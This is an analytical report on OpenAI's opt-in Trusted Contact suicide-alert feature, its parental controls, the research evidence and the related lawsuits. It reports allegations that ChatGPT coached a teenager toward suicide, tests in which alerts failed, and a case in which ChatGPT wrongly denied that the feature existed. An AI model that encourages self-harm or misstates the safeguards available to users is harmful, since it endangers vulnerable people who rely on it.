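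The simplest failure at this stage is that the contact is asleep. The message may also land in a spam folder or arrive while the contact is on a long flight. OpenAI doesn't mention asking the contact to confirm that they have seen the notice, and each account has only one contact, so there is no one else to try. Allowing two or three would be an obvious improvement, though more of the user's friends would then learn about each false alarm.

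A contact can also be the wrong person. A controlling partner might insist on being named, and an alert would then give that partner private information and an excuse to watch the user more closely. Relationships also change, so someone who was a good choice when named may later be the cause of the distress. OpenAI advises users to choose someone they know well and trust to respond with care, but neither the company nor its reviewers can check whether they have. The reviewers see the user's chats but know little about the contact.

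Either person can withdraw, but it is easier for the user, who can remove the contact in the settings at any time. A contact who has accepted must write to OpenAI's support staff, and OpenAI warns that the removal may take up to a week. During that week, an alert could presumably still go to a former partner or an exhausted friend who has asked to be removed.

### How enrolment limits the numbers

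OpenAI has not said how many people have a contact, so estimating the feature's reach requires some invented rates. If OpenAI's 2025 estimate still holds, 1.35 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) gives the same total. Suppose that 10% of these users write something serious enough for the monitoring to flag, that reviewers confirm 60% of the flags, and that half of the notified contacts reach the user in time.

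| Per week (invented rates) | 1% of users enrolled | 20% of users enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Users whose messages would merit a flag | 135,000 | 135,000 |
| Those who have a contact | 1,350 | 27,000 |
| Notices after review | 810 | 16,200 |
| Contacts who reach the user in time | 405 | 8,100 |
| Share of the 135,000 | 0.3% | 6% |

At 1% enrolment, 133,650 of the 135,000 would have nobody for OpenAI to alert. Even at 20% enrolment, four out of five would have no contact. Because the detection and enrolment rates multiply, better detection would barely help while enrolment is low. Raising the detection rate from 10% to 15% would reach about 200 more people a week, whereas raising enrolment from 1% to 2% would reach about 400 more.

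The example assumes that people in danger enrol at the same rate as everyone else. They might enrol more often if a past crisis showed them how useful such a contact can be, or less often if they don't want to trouble anyone. The 1.35 million also includes teenagers and people on work accounts, who can't enrol. OpenAI describes serious situations as rare, so 10% could be too high, but a lower figure would reduce both columns by the same proportion.

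Higher enrolment would give the reviewers more work. At 1% enrolment they would receive about eight flags an hour. At 20%, or 180 million users, they would receive about 160, and if each took ten minutes, OpenAI would need 27 reviewers on duty around the clock. If one in 10,000 enrolled users were also wrongly flagged each week, that would add 18,000 flags a week and raise the number of reviewers on duty to about 45. A company of OpenAI's size could afford this, but the team would no longer be small, and reviews would miss the one-hour target if hiring fell behind enrolment.

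### NPR's test in September 2026

Four months after the launch, NPR reporter Rhitu Chatterjee tried to find out how users learn about Trusted Contact. Chatterjee, her editor and several other people who already used ChatGPT had never seen a notice about it. A colleague, Megan Lim, then opened her first account. She got a welcome message and a prompt to pick a voice, but no mention of the feature.

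When Lim asked directly about Trusted Contact, ChatGPT replied that it saw no such feature and suggested she was "thinking of another app". After Chatterjee insisted, it corrected itself and accurately explained that users have to turn the feature on in the settings and that ChatGPT can't notify anyone if they haven't.

This was an informal test with one new account and a handful of existing ones, so it can't show what share of users OpenAI has told. It does show that an adult can join ChatGPT and start talking without hearing of the feature. OpenAI could tell users about Trusted Contact with a notice inside the product, which is what it promised when it changed ChatGPT's memory in June, according to the release notes.

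The wrong answer is also awkward because, by August, OpenAI's main help page suggested asking ChatGPT to check a contact's status. The June version did not include this suggestion. Users who followed it might have got the same reply as Lim, at least if they asked aloud.

Lim was using voice, and OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the feature is not available there, though the company is working on it. She seems to mean that it doesn't work in voice conversations at all, though she may have meant only that people can't set it up by voice. If it doesn't work in voice conversations, a user who had arranged a contact would lose that protection by speaking instead of typing. The gap has probably grown, since voice use has nearly doubled since July, according to the Filipino edition of OpenAI's November release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026).

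Raila also said that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress as someone types. Help is most relevant then, but enrolment is also hardest, because the user has to think of someone, find their email address and wait for them to accept, all while in crisis. A friend might accept within minutes, and the invitation could itself start a conversation. But if the friend doesn't open it until the next morning, OpenAI can't send them an alert that night.

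When asked how many people had signed up, Raila said the company had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. That description could fit the figures in either column of the table above, or much lower ones.

Little seems to have changed since then. The only entry on Trusted Contact in OpenAI's release notes up to 30 October is the launch announcement of 7 May, and the entries for 10 to 13 November don't mention the feature. But the notes also left out the summer's change to the help page, so OpenAI may have fixed what ChatGPT says about the feature without announcing it. OpenAI would probably have listed voice support, which would be a bigger change.

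### What suicide prevention specialists think

The specialists who spoke to NPR liked the idea more than how OpenAI introduced it. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins University, said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users "when they are not yet in an emergency".

A month earlier, Wilcox had set a higher standard for chatbots in general, telling NPR that somebody who intends to die needs a person "trained in suicide risk assessment" who can get them into care. Trusted contacts usually lack this training, so the feature's success depends partly on whether a friend can follow OpenAI's advice and connect the user with a professional.

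Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs the suicide prevention non-profit Now Matters Now, tried the set-up. She found the steps simple and the wording mostly easy to follow, though she thought it might have been harder if she had been very upset.

Earlier in 2026, Whiteside and her colleagues held focus groups with people who had suicidal thoughts or had survived attempts, and who sometimes used chatbots alongside human support. Participants wanted to choose in advance, while thinking clearly, someone they could reach when suicidal thoughts became overwhelming. This is the most direct evidence that some people at risk want something like Trusted Contact, but it comes from members of peer support groups, who have already told other people about their suicidal thoughts. Whiteside said the feature might particularly help people like them.

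Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, said that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to act on a chatbot's suggestion. This is because those who seriously consider suicide often believe that they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. She doubted that a bot could help someone overcome that reluctance, or replace the work a trained clinician does with a patient to identify the right contacts. But she also called the feature "another opportunity to provide human support and connection".

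Sophie Rottenberg's death illustrates this barrier. She died by suicide at 29 in February 2025, after confiding for months in a ChatGPT persona she called Harry. She had attentive parents, a best friend and a therapist, but according to her mother, Laura Reiley, none of them knew she was suicidal. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, but Reiley, who gave NPR the nearly 1,800-page chat log, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people.

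In several of the lawsuits, relatives had noticed that something was wrong. In Rottenberg's case, an alert would have told her family something they could not have learned otherwise, and they were well placed to act on it. But she had hidden her thoughts even from her therapist, so it is doubtful that she would have enrolled someone who might find out. People who hide their thoughts in this way could gain most from an alert, but they may also be the least likely to arrange one.

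The warmest praise for Trusted Contact comes from people connected with its development. OpenAI worked on it with the American Psychological Association, and its launch post quotes the association's chief executive, Arthur Evans, who says that choosing a trusted person in advance can make it easier to reach out. The post also quotes Munmun De Choudhury, a computer scientist on OpenAI's council on well-being. Neither cites results from the feature, which had only just launched. Vaile Wright, a senior director at the association, is warier of chatbots in general. Wright told NPR that safety guardrails "start to fail", and that many people turn to chatbots because they feel they would burden other people.

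### Evidence on social connection and safety plans

OpenAI bases Trusted Contact on the claim that social connection is one of the most important protections against suicide. It links to suicide prevention guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as shown by the web address in the Japanese edition of the launch post, *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026).

Long-term studies support the link. For *Social Integration and Suicide Mortality Among Men* (2014), Tsai, Lucas, Sania and colleagues followed nearly 35,000 American male health professionals for 24 years, during which 147 died by suicide. They measured each man's social connection using factors such as marriage, contact with friends and relatives, and membership of religious or other groups. After they adjusted for other risks, the most connected men had a 59% lower suicide rate than the least connected.

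Depression can make people withdraw from their friends, so part of that difference may reflect existing illness. The study also measured whole social lives built up over decades, so it can't show that one message to one friend would lower anybody's risk.

Safety plans are a closer comparison. A patient and a clinician list the patient's warning signs, things that help, people to contact and professionals to call, and agree how to make the patient's surroundings safer. Bryan, Mintz, Clemans and colleagues (2017) tested a similar method, which also lists sources of support, in *Effect of Crisis Response Planning vs. Contracts for Safety on Suicide Risk in U.S. Army Soldiers*. They randomly assigned 97 soldiers at risk of suicide either to make such a plan or to promise not to harm themselves. Over six months, an estimated 4.9% of the soldiers with a plan attempted suicide, compared with 19.0%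 of the others. Those percentages are based on only eight attempts, three among soldiers with a plan and five among the others.

Stanley, Brown, Brenner and colleagues (2018) studied many more people, 1,640 patients at nine hospitals for US veterans, in *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care of Suicidal Patients Treated in the Emergency Department*. Patients at five of the hospitals received a safety plan and follow-up phone calls, and those at the other four received the usual care. Over the next six months, 3.03% of the first group showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.29% of the second. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the hospitals could explain some of the gap. The study also can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the calls.

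*Safety Planning-Type Interventions for Suicide Prevention* (Nuij et al., 2021) pooled six studies with 3,536 participants. It found that people with a safety plan had a 43% lower risk of suicidal behaviour, but found no effect on suicidal thoughts. This is mildly encouraging for Trusted Contact, which is also meant to get someone through a crisis and doesn't address its causes.

Trusted Contact is only partly like a safety plan. A safety plan has several parts, and no trial has shown that the list of people to call is the part that works. With a safety plan, the patient makes the call, usually knows several people to try, and has discussed the choice with a clinician. With Trusted Contact, a company contacts one person based on an automated flag and a stranger's reading of a chat. This could help people who can't bring themselves to phone anyone, but the trials did not test it.

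The nearest match is a programme for teenagers, who can't use Trusted Contact. *Association of the Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention for Suicidal Adolescents With 11- to 14-Year Mortality Outcomes* (King, Arango, Kramer and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomised trial of 448 adolescents in psychiatric hospitals. They received either the usual treatment alone or the usual treatment plus support from caring adults they had named. Over the next 11 to 14 years, 13 of those who received the usual treatment alone died, compared with two of those who also received the support.

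This result is striking for such a simple idea, but it calls for caution because the researchers counted deaths from all causes, the numbers are small, and the first analysis of the trial had found little benefit over the first year. The programme also gave the adults far more support than OpenAI gives a contact, including a training session and weekly phone calls from staff for three months. OpenAI could adopt part of this by training contacts when they accept, instead of sending most of the advice with an alert.

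Research also supports Lockman's worry about people who feel they are a burden. *The Interpersonal Theory of Suicide* (Chu, Buchman-Schmitt, Stanley and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 122 samples of participants and found that people who felt both that they were a burden and that they did not belong were more likely to think about suicide, though the combined effect was modest. Most of the studies measured these feelings and suicidal thoughts at the same time, so it is unclear which came first. The order hardly matters for Trusted Contact, because if the two occur together, many of the people in most danger will be reluctant to name anybody.

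No study appears to have measured whether Trusted Contact prevents suicide attempts or deaths, or even whether contacts usually reach the user after an alert. Neither OpenAI nor the specialists who spoke to NPR cite one. OpenAI has published no figures on enrolment, alerts, false alarms or review times.

OpenAI could test Trusted Contact by showing an invitation to enrol to a random half of its adult users, then comparing the two halves regardless of who signed up. This would avoid the bias of comparing people who choose to enrol with people who don't. Deaths are too rare, and too hard for a technology company to trace, to be the main measure. But with consent, OpenAI could ask users and contacts a few weeks after each alert whether they had spoken to each other and whether it had helped.

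## Why is the feature for adults only, and why must they opt in?

Trusted Contact is limited to adults because OpenAI gave teenagers a separate system that sends alerts to a parent. OpenAI has never fully explained why adults have to opt in, but it has often described their conversations as private, and it has no reliable way of knowing whom to alert unless the user names someone. OpenAI first outlined both systems briefly in a post on 26 August 2025.

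### The plans of August 2025

In that post, OpenAI described two ways for ChatGPT to involve someone the user trusts. It might offer one-click messages or calls to saved contacts, with suggested wording, so that users could reach out themselves. OpenAI was also considering letting people "opt-in for ChatGPT to reach out to a designated contact" in severe cases. Trusted Contact combines these ideas. Users first see suggested conversation starters, and then OpenAI's staff decide whether to alert the contact.

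In a separate passage, alongside a promise of parental controls, OpenAI said it was exploring a way for teenagers to name an emergency contact "with parental oversight". ChatGPT could then connect them to someone able to step in.

The general feature was opt-in from its first public mention, but OpenAI did not explicitly restrict it to adults. The company wrote that "people" might opt in, although its separate plan for teenagers implied some division by age.

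On 2 September, OpenAI listed contacts as one of four areas of work and previewed its plans for the next 120 days. It gave details for only one of the four, protections for teenagers, and warned that some of the work would take longer. Parental controls arrived 34 days after the August post. Trusted Contact arrived after 254 days, more than four months after the 120-day period ended on 31 December. OpenAI put teenagers first, but it did not break a commitment, because it had only promised to launch as much as it could that year.

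### Alerts to parents

OpenAI launched its parental controls for teenagers on 29 September 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that either a parent or a teenager can invite the other to link accounts, and nothing changes until the other person accepts. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off voice, memory or image generation, and keep the teenager's chats out of model training. Linked accounts also get stricter content limits, which the parent can remove but the teenager can't.

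Alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked. If OpenAI's systems detect signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained staff reviews the situation. If they see acute distress, they contact the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI expected some false alarms but thought it "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent.

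Trusted Contact works in much the same way, except that the adult user has to start the process. A mother who is worried about her 17-year-old can send him an invitation, but if he is 23, she can only ask him to name her.

An obvious weakness of parental controls is that they are still optional. Reuters' *OpenAI to bring parental controls in ChatGPT after California teen’s suicide* (2025) describes them as something that parents and teenagers opt into together. A teenager can refuse the invitation, or accept it and later unlink the accounts, in which case OpenAI tells the parent. The parent also needs a reason to send an invitation. Raine and Raine allege that parents had "no visibility into their children's conversations" and no reason to suspect that ChatGPT could encourage suicide. A family like theirs might never have thought of linking accounts.

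Altman had seemed to promise something broader. On 16 September, hours before Matthew Raine testified to the Senate, Altman wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of any user under 18 who was having suicidal thoughts. If it could not reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities. He did not mention linked accounts. The alerts that OpenAI released 13 days later reach only parents who have linked their accounts, presumably because the company doesn't know who the other parents are.

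Parents may not be alerted even if their accounts are linked to their teens' accounts. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens and advertised parental notifications as one of its protections. Testers for Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) then explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and received no alerts. The institute, part of Common Sense Media, rated the product an "unacceptable risk". Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reported two alerts across all 450 test prompts, presumably from other accounts. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

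We can't infer from two alerts in 450 prompts that the system catches only 0.4% of emergencies. Many of the prompts may not have justified an alert, and a tester on a new account may not look much like a teenager in crisis. But the system's failure to send any alert after explicit talk of suicide on a dozen accounts is hard to excuse. The group now recommends that nobody under 18 use ChatGPT, as Chatterjee reported in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). A year earlier, OpenAI's launch post had quoted the group's Robbie Torney calling parental controls "a good starting point".

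Trusted Contact also relies on automated detection followed by a small team of reviewers. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of the feature, so it is unclear whether adults' contacts would also hear nothing.

OpenAI has apparently not released the other part of its plan for teenagers, a contact they choose themselves. It did not mention the option when it introduced parental controls or Trusted Contact. Teenagers can invite a parent or guardian to link accounts, but they can't name an aunt, a teacher or an older cousin. If a 17-year-old's parents have not linked an account, OpenAI has nobody to alert, and a teenager whose parents are part of the problem may have good reason not to invite them.

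Dropping the plan for teenagers was odd, because the trial that most resembles Trusted Contact, by King and colleagues, tested support from adults whom suicidal teenagers had named. OpenAI built the feature for adults instead, and there is less evidence about this kind of support for them.

### What OpenAI has said about adults

Altman's September post is the fullest account of how OpenAI thinks about age. He set out three principles, acknowledged that they conflict, and explained how the company would choose between them.

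The first was privacy. Altman argued that conversations with AI deserve the same protection as those with a doctor or lawyer, except when the risks are most serious. He also wanted users to have as much freedom as possible, which OpenAI described internally as "Treat our adult users like adults". He gave the difficult example of an adult who wants help writing a story depicting a suicide. He said ChatGPT should help, though it should not give instructions for suicide by default. For teenagers, Altman put safety ahead of privacy and freedom. ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with them, even for creative writing, and would apply the teenage rules to anyone whose age was in doubt.

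Altman's principles would explain why OpenAI alerts parents by default but lets adults decide for themselves. Applying them to Trusted Contact is a fairly safe inference, but he did not discuss contacts for adults, and his examples of freedom concern what ChatGPT will write, not whom OpenAI will alert.

His comparison with doctors also gives only limited support for opt-in, because therapists in the United States can generally break confidentiality to protect a patient who is in serious and imminent danger. If ChatGPT conversations had the same protection, OpenAI could sometimes alert a relative without the user's consent. Altman's exceptions included "threats to someone's life", which he listed separately from plans to harm others, so he may have meant to include suicide. He said such cases might go to human review, but he didn't say that anyone outside OpenAI would be told.

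OpenAI has good reasons to be more cautious than a therapist about sending alerts without consent. A therapist knows the patient, can ask questions and can lose their licence, while OpenAI's reviewers have only a text from someone they have never met, who may be writing fiction. These differences favour a high threshold for such alerts, but they don't show that the alerts would never be justified.

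In February 2026, OpenAI described the upcoming feature as one for "adult users" and noted that parents already received alerts about teenagers. At launch, it said it was extending its alerts "so anyone over 18 can choose" to add someone. OpenAI gave no reason for making the feature optional. The closest it came was quoting Arthur Evans of the American Psychological Association, who praised helping people choose a contact "while preserving their choice and autonomy".

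The law also treats minors and adults differently. Parents are responsible for their children's care, whereas an adult's relatives usually have no right to know about that person's mental health. The Raines cite a California statute that, as they describe it, requires a parent's involvement before a minor receives mental health treatment, with limited exceptions. They argue that mental health services for minors must include parental oversight and "mandatory safety interventions". That is a reasonable basis for compulsory alerts to parents, but it doesn't support the same rule for adults.

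### What the Raines ask the court to order

In their amended complaint of October 2025, the Raines ask for many changes to ChatGPT, most of them for minors. OpenAI has since moved towards several of these changes, usually in a weaker or voluntary form.

OpenAI already required users under 18 to have a parent's permission (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), it announced software to estimate users' ages. On 30 October 2026, it also announced plans to let ChatGPT end chats that fixate on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The same announcement included a Community Safety Report due in 2027 (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026).

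| What the Raines want | What OpenAI has built or announced | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory age verification | Software that estimates age; ID checks in some cases or countries | Partial |
| Parental consent and controls for all minors | A rule requiring permission; controls for families that link accounts | Partial |
| Automatic end to conversations about self-harm or suicide methods | Planned for chats that fixate on violence, not for self-harm | None |
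| Mandatory reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts | Alerts to linked parents after human review | Partial |
| Fixed refusals that users can't get around | Trained refusals, and classifiers that block some replies | Partial |
| Prominent warnings about psychological dependency | Suggestions to take a break in long sessions | Slight |
| No marketing to minors without proper safety disclosures | A teenage version whose advertised protections partly failed in tests | Disputed |
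| Quarterly audits by an independent monitor | A safety report that OpenAI will publish itself | Slight |
| Deletion of models and data built from minors' chats without proper safeguards | A setting that keeps a linked teenager's chats out of training | Slight |

The Raines filed this list three weeks after OpenAI introduced parental controls and still asked for controls covering "all minor users", so the voluntary version evidently did not satisfy them. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, had already dismissed OpenAI's plans as an attempt to "shift the debate", according to Al Jazeera's *OpenAI announces parental controls for ChatGPT after teen’s suicide*. He said that Adam's case was about a product that "actively coached a teenager to suicide", not one that had failed to be helpful. Even a perfect alert system would not address that complaint, because alerting a parent or friend does not correct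 a dangerous reply.

OpenAI's refusal to end conversations about self-harm is probably deliberate. Ending a chat may deprive someone planning an attack of a useful tool, but it may also end the only conversation that someone in despair is having. Under the Raines' broad wording, ChatGPT could cut off a teenager who says that he has hurt himself and wants to stop. It could avoid this problem by refusing to discuss methods while continuing to talk.

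Of all these demands, mandatory reporting to parents is the closest to Trusted Contact. The Raines want compulsory alerts to parents whenever a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. Trusted Contact, by contrast, is an opt-in feature for adults, who can choose a friend, a neighbour or anyone else over 18 as their contact, and OpenAI alerts that person only about serious concerns.

Parental controls come much closer to what the Raines asked for, since they cover minors and alert their parents. The main remaining difference is that the Raines wanted alerts to be compulsory. Zane Shamblin's parents also asked for compulsory reports, but to emergency contacts, which could cover adults. OpenAI has moved towards the plaintiffs on who should receive an alert, but it still lets users choose whether to have alerts.

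### The case for asking adults first

An alert can't be taken back, even if the reviewers mistook a short story for the user's own suicidal thoughts and told his brother. Adults usually decide for themselves who knows about their health, and a user may have reasons for keeping quiet that a reviewer can't see, such as a custody dispute or a job in the family business.

By enrolling, users also accept that OpenAI's staff may read conversations in which they discuss suicide. Some people would mind this more than a call from a friend. Altman's exception for threats to someone's life suggests that OpenAI might review some of these chats even if users don't enrol, but those who enrol at least know that it can happen.

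Opting in also lets users choose their own contact. If OpenAI picked one, it would probably start with a parent or spouse, which could be dangerous for someone living with a violent partner or hiding their sexuality from their family. Users can still choose badly, or under pressure, but they know far more about their relationships than OpenAI does. The contact can also refuse the invitation, whereas a compulsory system could send an alarming message to an ex-husband who had never agreed to help.

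Finally, compulsory alerts might make people hide their distress. Someone who knows that ChatGPT will tell his wife may stop mentioning suicide, or move to a chatbot without alerts. OpenAI could then neither alert his wife nor offer him a helpline. This is plausible, and many users were angry when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report threats against others to the police. But nobody appears to have measured how many people would do this, and alerts can only deter users who know about them. If most users overlook a new alert system, as NPR's reporters overlooked Trusted Contact, it won't deter many at first.

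### The case against relying on users

An opt-in feature works badly for people who hide how ill they are, as Sophie Rottenberg did. She may have believed that she was protecting her family and friends, but respecting her choice means accepting that nobody who loved her would find out how ill she was.

The argument from autonomy is also weaker in a crisis, because suicidal thoughts can pass and someone who rejects help one night may be grateful for it a week later. Trusted Contact partly allows for this by letting people opt in beforehand, while they are thinking clearly, but it doesn't help those who didn't think to do so in time.

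Most users without a contact have probably not made a decision about it. A man who has never heard of the feature has no contact because that is OpenAI's default, not because he chose privacy over safety. OpenAI can't infer from this what he would want, so respect for autonomy is a reason to ask him rather than leave him to find the setting.

Requiring users to opt in also shifts work from OpenAI to them. OpenAI runs the product, monitors the conversations and knows how its safeguards can fail, but the person in danger has to learn about the feature, choose someone, explain the risk to them and check that they accept. That is a lot to ask of a depressed person who is struggling to answer texts.

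These arguments concern different people. Adam Raine allegedly wrote that he wanted somebody to find a sign of his plans and stop him, and Joshua Enneking allegedly waited for help to come. People like them might well say yes if ChatGPT offered to involve someone at the right moment, although Adam was too young for the adult version. A better invitation could therefore reach them without weakening consent. People like Rottenberg might say no every time, so only an alert without consent would reliably involve someone else.

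### Alternatives to the present design

At sign-up, ChatGPT could ask every new adult user whether they want to name a contact, and make it equally easy to say no. NPR compared this to listing an emergency contact at a doctor's office. Existing users could see the same question once, and again after a few months if they put off the decision. Some people who came for help with a spreadsheet would find it strange to be asked about a crisis, and some would skip the question without reading it. But everyone would get the choice, and the contact would still have to accept. This would keep nearly all the advantages of opt-in and remove its worst flaw, so it is hard to see why OpenAI hasn't done it. The company may worry about losing new users at sign-up or overloading its small team of reviewers, but it has not said so.

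Turning the feature on by default would be difficult because an alert needs a recipient. OpenAI can switch on parental alerts by default only after a parent and teenager have linked their accounts. For adults, the nearest equivalent would be to require a contact's name at sign-up and let people remove it later. Many would type anything to get past the screen, and others would feel pushed into naming a relative, which is a particular problem for people whose relatives are unsafe. It would be better to require only a yes or no answer on whether they want to add a contact.

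OpenAI could send **alerts without consent** only when reviewers believe that someone is about to die. This has the strongest moral case of the alternatives, because it could reach people who would never enrol, and it resembles what a therapist may do. The practical problem is finding the right person to alert. ChatGPT may remember that a user has a sister called Anna without having her phone number, and a guess could send the news to a stranger or to the person the user is most afraid of. OpenAI has published no evidence about its reviewers' accuracy, and it would need such evidence to justify that risk.

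Police officers can go to someone's home when no friend is available, and the user wouldn't have to choose them in advance. But an unexpected visit can frighten a person in crisis, and it may not solve the problem. Police checked on Zane Shamblin in June 2025 at his father's request, and he died the next month. This one case shows that such visits can't replace continuing help, but not that they are useless.

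### Why OpenAI calls the police about violence but not suicide

In August 2025, OpenAI said that it "may refer" an imminent threat against another person to the police, but was "currently" not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. It made a partial exception for teenagers in September, when Altman promised that the company would contact the authorities if harm was imminent and parents could not be reached. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still working out when and how to do this.

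The rule about violence has become firmer since then. In *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026, OpenAI wrote that "we notify law enforcement" when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. It added that its criteria were flexible because a user may not state the target, means and timing of an attack. The publication followed the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, after which OpenAI revised its rules.

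For people at risk of suicide, the same post described crisis resources, encouragement to contact professionals or loved ones, and advice to seek emergency help in the most serious cases. It mentioned parental alerts and the upcoming contact feature, but not police referral, so the policy for adults seems not to have changed since August 2025.

This difference is defensible. The target of an attack has not agreed to any risk, so the attacker shouldn't get to decide whether anyone warns the target. A suicidal person is both the source of the danger and its potential victim, so their wishes carry more weight. But OpenAI can't base the whole policy on those wishes, because an acute crisis may distort them. A severe and immediate danger could justify calling for help even if a milder one would not.

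The number of users at risk is another obstacle to police referrals. OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or at least 15 a week, Bot Mutiny reported. The company gave no breakdown, so it is unknown whether any involved self-harm. An estimated 1.35 million users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. Referring 1% of them would mean about 13,500 referrals a week, hundreds of times the present number. Those users live all over the world, and police forces differ greatly in how they treat someone who is suicidal. A much stricter threshold would make the number manageable but miss more people.

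### Lawsuits, earlier plans or a principle about adults

OpenAI's documents fit three explanations of the design to different degrees. None of them gives a direct account of why the company chose it.

The lawsuits explain parental controls better than they explain Trusted Contact. OpenAI introduced the controls 34 days after the Raines sued, and the controls resemble several of the measures the Raines want the court to order. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had raised Adam's death with the company, also gave input on the controls. Trusted Contact came much later, is for adults instead of teenagers, and is optional, whereas plaintiffs asked for mandatory measures.

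The suits may still have kept the adult feature on OpenAI's agenda. In its coverage of the February announcement, Futurism said the company was fighting "a growing stack" of lawsuits. The cases involving adults had been filed in November, and OpenAI first explicitly described the feature as being for adults in the February announcement. The timing suggests a connection, but OpenAI had already built alerts for teenagers, and adults were a natural next step.

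Futurism also wrote that OpenAI set up its two expert groups after reports of mental health crises and news of the Raine lawsuit. The part about the lawsuit can't be entirely right, because a week after the Raines sued, OpenAI said it had begun convening its well-being council "earlier this year" and had worked with its network of physicians over the past year. The groups may well have been a response to the earlier reports.

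OpenAI's launch post for Trusted Contact doesn't mention any lawsuits, and the company said in November 2025 that it would keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". This is weak evidence that the lawsuits didn't influence the feature, because a company being sued has an obvious reason not to present a new safeguard as a response to the lawsuits. Leaving them out of the post also doesn't show that they mattered.

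An earlier plan explains the feature's design much better. In its August post, OpenAI had already described an opt-in feature with a designated contact, limited to severe cases, and it launched almost exactly that. But the post appeared on the day the Raines sued, so it isn't proof that the plan was much older than the lawsuit. OpenAI said in September that its work on distress was "already underway" and that it had begun building tools for families earlier in the year, but it had said only that it was "exploring" and "considering" contacts.

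The plan could also have been a response to deaths that had not led to lawsuits. Laura Reiley wrote about her daughter Sophie in The New York Times on 18 August 2025, eight days before OpenAI's post. She and her husband chose not to sue. OpenAI did not name the "recent heartbreaking cases" that led it to publish early, so we can only guess whether Sophie's was among them. But Sophie was 29 and her family knew nothing, so her story fits an adult contact feature better than Adam's does.

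The best explanation of why OpenAI made the feature opt-in is a principle about adults' freedom. In the August post, OpenAI proposed the opt-in and cited privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police. Altman's post three weeks later gave adults more freedom than teenagers. He said OpenAI used the phrase about adults "internally," which suggests that the idea was older than his post and could have shaped the August plan.

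However, commercial caution would have led to the same design. Adults were already complaining about OpenAI's new safety measures in September 2025, as Belanger reported in *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage, “Treat us like adults”* (2025). A company that wanted to keep those customers would avoid telling their relatives about their chats without permission, whatever it believed about autonomy. Internal drafts from before 26 August 2025 could show which consideration came first, and whether OpenAI ever seriously considered alerts that adults had not opted into.

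## What does the new feature change in court?

Trusted Contact has changed little in court so far. No judge appears to have ruled on it, and none of the California suits seems to have reached trial. If one does, the plaintiffs may be able to show jurors the feature as proof that OpenAI could have alerted someone earlier. OpenAI could also face a new kind of claim if an alert fails. But the feature probably doesn't oblige the company to alert relatives of adults who never turned it on, since a California appeals court has refused to require even a psychiatrist to alert a patient's relatives.

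### Where the cases stand

Judge Murphy's February 2026 order names 12 cases, but press counts differ. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13, probably including one brought by Taylor Rose Knowlton. Plaintiffs' lawyers had listed that case in a spreadsheet they emailed to San Francisco Superior Court, but the court left it out because the court had no evidence of proper notice. Mealey's' *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) counted 10, which it called an initial batch.

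The proceeding, JCCP 5431, has grown quickly since then. In late July it had about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By 1 December it had 33 (The San Francisco Focal, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*).

Judge Ethan Schulman now runs the proceeding. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August he appointed four lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member committee for the plaintiffs, and warned that he would restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate. Murphy had paused most steps only until a trial judge took over, so the cases can move again. Neither side appears to have announced a trial date or a settlement, and Swift thought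 the litigation could last for years.

The biggest open question is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues in its court filings that it is a service, which would put it outside strict product liability. This argument has some merit because ChatGPT writes each reply for one person, as an adviser would. But OpenAI also supplies the same model to hundreds of millions of people, and the families mostly complain about features that all users share. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, allowing her product claims where they concerned the app's design but not the ideas its characters expressed. That ruling doesn't bind Schulman. Appeals from his court would go to California's First Appellate District, whose published decisions bind trial judges across the state.

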